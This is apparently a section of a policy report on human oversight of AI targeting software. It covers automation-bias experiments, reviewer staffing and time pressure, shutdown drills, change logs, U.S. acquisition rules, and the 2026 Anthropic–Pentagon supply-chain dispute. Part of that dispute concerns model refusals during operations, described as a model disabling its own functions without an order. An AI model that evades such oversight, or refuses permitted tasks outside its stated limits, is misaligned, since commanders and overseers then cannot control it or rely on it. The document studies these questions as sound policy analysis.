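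Cadets did respond to information about a system's reliability, switching answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. For the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. It would be in a unit whose test reports are accurate, but in this experiment the researchers made the tested and untested advisers equally likely to be wrong, so cadets gained nothing by trusting the tested one more. A unit that learned to trust such statements without checking them could be misled by a system like the U.S. Air Force one that reported 90 per cent confidence but was right about a quarter of the time.

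The experiment varied one sentence about the adviser's testing. Targeting software usually displays a separate confidence score for each object, which could help more because reviewers can use the scores to decide where to look first. None of these studies measured whether such scores help people catch wrong outputs.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI systems whose features varied. The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it had a degree of human control, was more precise, served non-lethal purposes or came under international oversight. The survey measured attitudes, since the officers did not have to check or override anything. It also suggests that human review could add confidence without adding any checking, if a commander trusts a target list more because a person reviewed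 it and the reviewer trusts it because the software came with good test results.

### Time pressure

These experiments don't settle whether hurried reviewers catch fewer wrong recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn expected time limits to matter but set no hypothesis about them, because they thought earlier research had established the relationship. They also note that earlier work was often limited to aviation and pilots. In their own experiment, difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the plane was hidden, and the harder rounds always came last, so haste, poor visibility and tiredness could all have affected the same rounds. The published rates for following wrong advice come only from the easier rounds.

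Some participants in the Australian experiment found the 20-second clips too long and felt no urgency. The researchers think people might have relied on the labels more if they had felt rushed.

A civilian study comes closer to the workload of an analyst with a long list. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which groups of three psychologists or computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. At their pace, one person could get through the 288 alerts in the earlier invented example in 72 minutes instead of almost ten hours. But the workshops can't show how many errors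 the hurry caused, because Faas and colleagues were studying how people experience the work and had only 12 participants and no slower group for comparison.

The effect of hurry probably also depends on what happens when time runs out. A reviewer on the loop who takes too long loses the chance to override a wrong recommendation, but a reviewer in the loop can leave the target unapproved. An experiment could give both kinds of reviewer the same recommendations, some for 20 seconds and some for two minutes, and count the wrong ones they stopped. Until somebody does this with targeting staff, the claim that fast approvals are careless rests on common sense and the officers' accounts. Both are reasonable grounds for concern, but neither shows how much time is enough.

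### Deciding first and setting the criteria

In both aircraft experiments, participants had to answer before they received advice. This is a sensible precaution in principle, because it gives people their own answer to compare with the recommendation. But every participant did this, so the results can't show whether it reduced automation bias. The researchers also reminded participants of their first answer before letting them change it, which may have encouraged them to keep it.

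People who decide before seeing the AI's answer may stick to their decision against good advice as well as bad, so a unit that adopted this practice might catch more false alerts but also dismiss more real ones. To measure both effects, researchers would need a second group that sees the AI's answer together with the picture. The Australian participants did see labels and images together, and the labels didn't sway them significantly, but their task was different and the study had no group that decided first.

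Analysts who use targeting software usually see a recommendation first, because the software is meant to find the objects. They couldn't judge every object in an area independently first without doing all the work the software was meant to save. But they could do it for a sample, or for a building after the software gives its location but before it gives its label. If the cadets' results reflect the benefit of deciding first, analysts who see the label at the start may do worse than 8.3 per cent.

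The studies provide even less evidence on whether people check more carefully if they set the search criteria themselves. The aircraft researchers chose the three features that defined an enemy plane, and the Australian cadets were given their rules of engagement. Choosing the criteria might make people more alert to their weaknesses. For example, a commander who decided to include lorries would know that civilians drive them too. It might equally make people more reluctant to admit that the criteria were wrong. The case for human control of search criteria therefore has to be based on the law, on who has the necessary knowledge, and on accidents such as the Tornado shootdown.

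### What the system leaves out

The aircraft experiments have a serious gap in that they could detect only errors of commission. Participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure how often people miss something because a system fails to mention it. A 2026 commentary in the defence publication War on the Rocks distinguishes classic automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one, from software that narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice.

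An error of omission may involve an enemy launcher or a civilian building near an approved target. Reviewers have more trouble catching the second kind because a missing warning may only mean missing data, as with Palantir's check for civilian buildings. Researchers could measure these errors by giving analysts a list of targets with recent photographs, removing the software's warning from a few targets beside schools, and counting how many of those the analysts notice. They could then compare the results with those of a control group working without the software to see whether people had stopped looking because they expected a warning.

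### Long watches and shutdown

In the aircraft experiments, about half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey. A fielded system should be right far more often, and people may watch it for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If so, short experiments in which the AI is often wrong probably make reviewers look more alert than they would be on an ordinary shift.

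Researchers plant so many errors to keep the number of reviews manageable. To detect a fall from, for example, 80 to 60 per cent in the share of wrong outputs that people catch, they need about 80 independent judgements on wrong outputs in each group. Each group therefore has to review 160 outputs if half are wrong, but 4,000 if one in 50 is wrong, which takes about 22 hours at 20 seconds each. That is feasible for an army with a training centre but hardly for a survey.

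None of these experiments tested taking over from a system after long monitoring, or gave anybody the authority to shut one down. Participants could reject a single recommendation, but then they received the next one from the same system. The Australian cadets who lost faith in the labels could only ignore them. Other trials test whether people will hand decisions over to a machine. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes an October 2025 trial in which medics chose whether to delegate decisions about treating the wounded to a "medic" that they learned only afterwards was an AI. Willingness to delegate is weak evidence of how quickly somebody would take the decisions back.

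To decide to shut a system down, rather than just reject an output, an operator has to remember several errors and conclude that the system itself has a fault. Suppose a crew expects one wrong output in 50, and three of the first ten are wrong. A working system would produce that many errors by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so there is a strong case for stopping. But to recognise this, the crew has to know the expected error rate, and one person has to see all three errors. If three analysts in different rooms see one error each, each may reasonably put it down to bad luck.

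A direct test would have crews monitor a simulated system over several shifts, introduce a fault late on, and record how long they took to notice it and to stop the system. In half of the crews, the operator alone could decide to stop it, while in the others the operator would have to ask a commander. The measured times could replace the invented nine minutes and 20 minutes in the earlier example of a runaway system. A simulator would probably overstate people's willingness to stop the system, because stopping a simulated air-defence system puts nobody in danger.

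## What a unit needs in order to oversee such a system

Armed forces can work out how many reviewers a target list requires without waiting for better experiments. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led U.S. Central Command before Cooper, as saying that the command built a system able to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 1,000 targets, as an Israeli officer described doing with Lavender's, the job takes about 5.6 person-hours, which one person could finish in half a twelve-hour shift. At 30 minutes per target, it takes 500 person-hours, or about 42 twelve-hour shifts, with 21 people reviewing at any given time over 24 hours.

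Thirty minutes per target is only an assumption, and the unit would probably need more people. If reviewers concentrate for eight hours of a twelve-hour shift, the unit needs 63 shifts. If they reject half of what they see, they have to review 2,000 candidates to approve 1,000 targets. Lawyers and imagery specialists also need time for their part of the work. Staff can do some of this work before a campaign, but only for targets they already know about.

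Targets also arrive unevenly. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff point out in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a U.S. Army War College paper, that software could turn one satellite pass over an enemy base into thousands of possible targets within seconds, which would then wait in a queue. If 1,000 arrive at once, 21 people spending 30 minutes on each need almost 24 hours to clear them, and the average target waits about 12 hours. A mobile launcher will have moved by then. At 20 seconds each, the same 21 people clear the queue in 16 minutes, which helps explain the pressure to hurry.

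### What a commander can know in ninety seconds

One officer with very little time often has to give the final approval, however many reviewers there are. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives an AI recommendation at 2.47 a.m. and has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. A coalition partner supplied the model, and its intelligence staff spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The commander has met none of them. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94, and the unit's legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice.

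In ninety seconds, the commander can learn, if somebody recorded it, which model made the recommendation, where its data came from and whether anyone checked the target by other means. The commander doesn't have time to repeat 16 hours of intelligence work or find out whether a score of 0.94 is reliable in this terrain.

Under the law of command responsibility, which The Cove takes from Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders answer for subordinates they are supposed to supervise. A partner's model is harder to supervise than a subordinate. The commander in the example doesn't know at first whether the strike has to meet the partner's standard or Australia's. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", but Australia has published no standard for AI recommendations. According to The Cove, Australian commanders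 in practice follow whichever standard the partner built into the tool.

In the example, the strike goes well, but the article calls this luck because the commander had to invent a procedure on the spot. It proposes that units write one beforehand. The operator would state the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item. The legal officer would then go through five questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not come from the AI. Thirty seconds for five questions leaves six seconds each, which is too short to establish that a building is a barracks but long enough for a lawyer to check whether staff did so that afternoon.

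Oliverio reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI. The Australian example supports them, since a conscientious commander could follow procedure in approving a strike and still have no way to notice an outdated record. The Pentagon usually responds to concerns about speed by saying that people make the decisions. Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". A Pentagon official told CNN that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities, although the directive contains no such requirement.

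### Staff who can refuse

Reviewers need the standing to reject a target as well as the time to review it. The Cove suggests that a second officer should have to approve an AI-recommended strike if the likely civilian harm is above a set level, or if the recommendation comes from a partner's system. The unit would decide in advance what rank this officer holds and how much delay is acceptable. A captain, for example, is unlikely to keep rejecting targets that a colonel has put on a list. If the second officer doesn't answer in time, the strike could either lapse or go ahead with the officer's silence counted as consent, and the unit has to decide which.

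The questions commanders ask also affect how willing a shift is to reject targets. If they ask only how many targets it approved, a rejection looks like falling behind. The Israeli officers' accounts of superiors who kept demanding targets suggest how this pressure feels to subordinates. A commander could also ask how many targets the shift rejected and why, since a week without rejections means either that the list is exceptionally good or that the shift isn't really reviewing it.

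Lowrance and colleagues want several officers to have the authority to approve attacks, and would let a busy headquarters pass targets to another that shares responsibility for the area. This gives each reviewer more time without delaying the attack. The second headquarters may know the area less well, though, so it needs to receive the evidence along with the target.

### Training on known errors

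Lowrance and colleagues give a simple example of a predictable failure. A model trained on summer photographs of vehicles in the open is likely to make mistakes in winter when the vehicles are partly hidden. A crew that knows this can check winter detections more carefully. The Cove cites a less obvious problem, which better images would not correct, from Peter Layton, who wrote about Lavender for the British think tank RUSI. Layton argues that AI gives more weight to things that are easy to measure, favours easy targets over difficult ones, and encourages its users to act.

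The article proposes teaching officers about AI targeting when they enter the service and again at staff college, because military education changes more slowly than anything else in the system. This seems sensible, but a general course can't cover the faults of a particular version of a model. To learn about those, the unit needs results from tests of the version it uses, run in conditions similar to its own.

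Units could also test their reviewers. In an exercise, instructors would add 20 false targets to the queue, some from misread images and some from old records, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they catch 12, the commander knows that review at that pace misses about two in five such errors, and can repeat the exercise with more time to see whether they catch more. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked this kind of practice.

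### Records and corrections

If an officer lowers a confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, the software should store both values, the time, the officer's name and the reason. The same applies to a new target class or a larger focus area. Without this record, a commander who takes over at a change of shift doesn't know which settings are deliberate. Investigators need the record as well. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI involved. Investigators will find that hard to judge if nobody knows what the AI was set to find.

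The Cove recommends a written review after every strike that began with an AI recommendation. The review would name the model, the score, the evidence people used to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data. Higher headquarters would then compare reviews from different units, which could reveal a fault that no single unit sees often enough to recognise.

The article also proposes a flag for recommendations from models that have recently changed, or whose training data is of unknown origin or came from a partner. The flag would allow a strike but require more documentation and a review afterwards. That keeps the process fast, but people may learn to ignore a flag that never delays anything, as may have happened with the warnings about old intelligence on Iran. Requiring the second officer's approval for flagged recommendations would give the flag some effect before the attack.

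An analyst's correction has to reach both the model and the target record. Lowrance and colleagues describe a process for correcting the model in which analysts check some raw images without prompting from the software, and developers add its missed targets and false alarms to the training data. This improves the next version of the model but leaves the current target list unchanged. At Minab, the analyst's remarks about the school never reached the target database. A correction should therefore also go to the person who owns the record, and the target should stay suspended until that person answers.

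Suspension would give a junior analyst power over a list that senior officers want to finish. Analysts will sometimes be wrong, but an unnecessary suspension usually delays only one attack. To limit the damage, the unit could set a deadline for the owner's answer and let a senior officer lift the suspension under their own name.

### Shutdown drills and restarts

Staff who can't work without the software are unlikely to switch it off. In a video that Palantir posted in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, praised Maven for replacing a process in which people moved detections by hand in eight or nine systems. If a headquarters has since retired those systems, or its staff have forgotten how to use them, shutting down Maven would also stop much of its targeting work.

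A useful shutdown drill continues for several hours after the stop command, while staff recall the doubtful entries and put the most urgent targets through a slower process. Timing each step would show a commander how much a shutdown disrupts the unit's work. The disruption may be smaller than people fear, and knowing that would make commanders readier to order a shutdown.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that designers should specify this slower process from the start. They accept that it may be safer for a system to stop than to carry on when its model is unavailable, but an armed force with no replacement then cannot continue its work. They also warn that an update can change the kinds of mistakes a model makes even if it improves the model overall, so they want armed forces to be able to keep an old version or go back to it.

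Before a unit restarts a repaired system, someone has to decide whether its earlier test results still apply. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. The Cove proposes that Australia repeat this review for decision-support systems whenever developers update, retrain or replace the model. Legal scholars still disagree about whether the law requires this. A full legal review after every minor update would be impractical. A unit could instead keep a few hundred local images with known answers, run each new version on them, and restart only the functions that make no more errors than before.

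### What U.S. acquisition rules ask for

Units can write their own procedures, but they can't add a change log or a way to restore the previous version if the software came without them, so the people who buy the system have to ask for these functions. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's rules prompt buyers to do this. The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which tells programme offices what plans to write before development begins.

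The researchers invented a programme called Targeting AI, which combines images, radar and intercepted communications and recommends targets to a human operator. They followed it through the planning phase and checked at each step whether the pathway and related guidance made clear what the office should do. They repeated this for an ordinary flight-planning program, to separate problems specific to AI from general vagueness. The rules were generally adequate for flight planning, but for the targeting system the researchers rated the guidance as explicit in one area and partial in the other four.

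| Area | Rating for the targeting system | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents that an office might overlook |
| Training data | Partial | Where the data came from, how good the labels are, which version developers used |
| Security and traceability | Partial | Which data and model version produced the software now in the field |
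| Updates | Partial | How far performance must fall before someone retrains or re-approves the model |
| Human oversight | Partial | Which document sets out the oversight plan, and who checks it before development starts |

The pathway has no dedicated document for human oversight. The Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI call for accountability and for ways to override a system. But the pathway does not require an office to show, before it starts building, that operators will be able to override the system. Lugo and Davis warn that a targeting system could reach the field without documented limits on its use or an explicit technical means of override. They also found that offices may treat a substantial change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs.

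The two researchers propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI, which must cover oversight, the history of the training data, and the conditions for retraining the system or returning to an old version. Even a short oversight plan would help units if it named who may change the search criteria and who may stop the system.

The study covers written rules and an imaginary programme, so it doesn't show that any real office forgot to plan for oversight. A good office can use the supplementary guidance without being told to. Davis is a software engineering researcher, and the team member with acquisition experience made all the ratings alone, so another expert might have rated some areas differently. The absence of a dedicated oversight document is easier to check than the ratings and depends little on judgement.

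### Whether the supplier also sets limits

Suppliers already set some limits when they choose target classes and default thresholds. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over whether a supplier may also forbid certain uses. Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of Maven, held a $200 million Pentagon contract. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use", and when Anthropic refused, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk in March. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

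Hegseth relied on two laws that define such a risk differently, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the law on sabotage or subversion by an adversary, ruling that a company that openly enforces its contract terms does not fit that law's definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim".

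The other law covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive doesn't matter. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" its good intentions. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude, but this ruling doesn't ban it from the rest of the federal government.

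On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse expects it to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

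The Pentagon argues that a military can't depend on a tool whose maker decides which lawful missions it will support. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, makes this argument about "operational uncertainty" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. But Anthropic says in its rehearing request that it had agreed to drop every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's summary, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Michael may have been describing the company's ordinary terms.

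Anthropic says Claude isn't ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026. The company also argues that the appeals court has turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any contractor. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

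Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after deployment. The court's majority relied instead on the company's training of the model, the updates it could in theory send, and past refusals that the company later resolved. Whether or not the ruling was right, such refusals matter to a unit because a model that declines a task during an operation in effect shuts down one of its own functions without an order from the chain of command. A unit can plan much more easily around a limit that the supplier has stated in writing and the unit has tested in advance.

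Anthropic's two conditions also did not address most of the problem of mistaken targets. Claude ranked targets in Iran, but the ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover this use because people approved the strikes. Neither condition would have protected a school on an advisory target list. If the Pentagon replaces Claude in Maven with another model, the ranking and the typical mistakes may change, so users will need new test results.

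Wei and Shu would give control to the state. In their design, commercial models only supply analysis, while the government's own software decides which model handles a task, applies the limits, keeps the logs and requires a person's approval before any attack. An armed force could then replace a supplier without losing its rules or records. This is good for accountability, since governments answer for their attacks and suppliers mostly don't. But Wei and Shu haven't tested the proposal, and it protects civilians only as well as the government's own limits do. According to the officers, the Israeli army lowered Lavender's cut-off score without any supplier forcing it to.

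### The cost in speed

Many officers would object that an enemy who skips these steps will shoot first. Lowrance and colleagues expect a war between major armies to involve thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles that threaten U.S. forces directly and won't stay in one place. Those vehicles could fire or escape while they await review. The paper therefore proposes a controller that decides how much human checking each target gets, based on the model's confidence, the danger to civilians and friendly troops, and how much risk the commander accepts. Targets with high scores could skip the earlier checks, but a person would still have to authorise every attack.

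This would shorten the queue, but it depends heavily on the confidence score, which can be high for a wrong match and does not reflect the age of a database entry. If people skip the earlier checks, the officer who authorises the attack has to find every remaining error, perhaps in ninety seconds.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) objects more broadly to controlling machines closely. It argues that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them, and that it gives up military advantages. It proposes mission command instead, in which leaders set the aim and the acceptable risk and trust subordinates to work out the rest. But mission command also involves setting constraints and monitoring progress, so a commander who used it with machines would not have to supervise them constantly but would still need search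 criteria, a focus area and some way to notice trouble. The trust also depends on demonstrated competence in the task at hand, which for a machine means test results.

Most of the steps in this section, including training, drills, change logs and a route for corrections, require money and staff before a battle but take no time during it. The second officer and the spoken checks do take time during an attack, but a unit can cap that time or drop the second officer when its own troops are under fire.

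Longer reviews take the most staff time, but not every target needs one. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets are buildings or stand near civilians and get 30 minutes each, while the other 800 are military vehicles in open country and get two minutes each. The total is about 127 person-hours, or 11 twelve-hour shifts, instead of the 42 shifts needed to give every target 30 minutes. Targets have to be sorted by the kind of object and how recent the evidence is. If they were sorted by label, an old entry reading "naval base" would get only a two-minute review.

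Buildings also don't move, so the delay often does little harm, and staff can review many of them before a war starts. The main exception is a surprise attack, such as the first day in Iran, when commanders want to hit everything at once. Even then, staff can check the targets in advance. The Minab record had been out of date for years, and a photograph taken a month before the strike would have been just as useful as one taken that day.

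The objection is strongest for mobile weapons that appear without warning. If a launcher is about to fire at a city, a commander may reasonably accept a 20-second review and the extra mistakes it brings. Kurilla's successors could still report, at least within the armed forces, how many of each day's targets were such weapons. If 50 out of 1,000 were, the other 950 had no urgent reason for a 20-second review.
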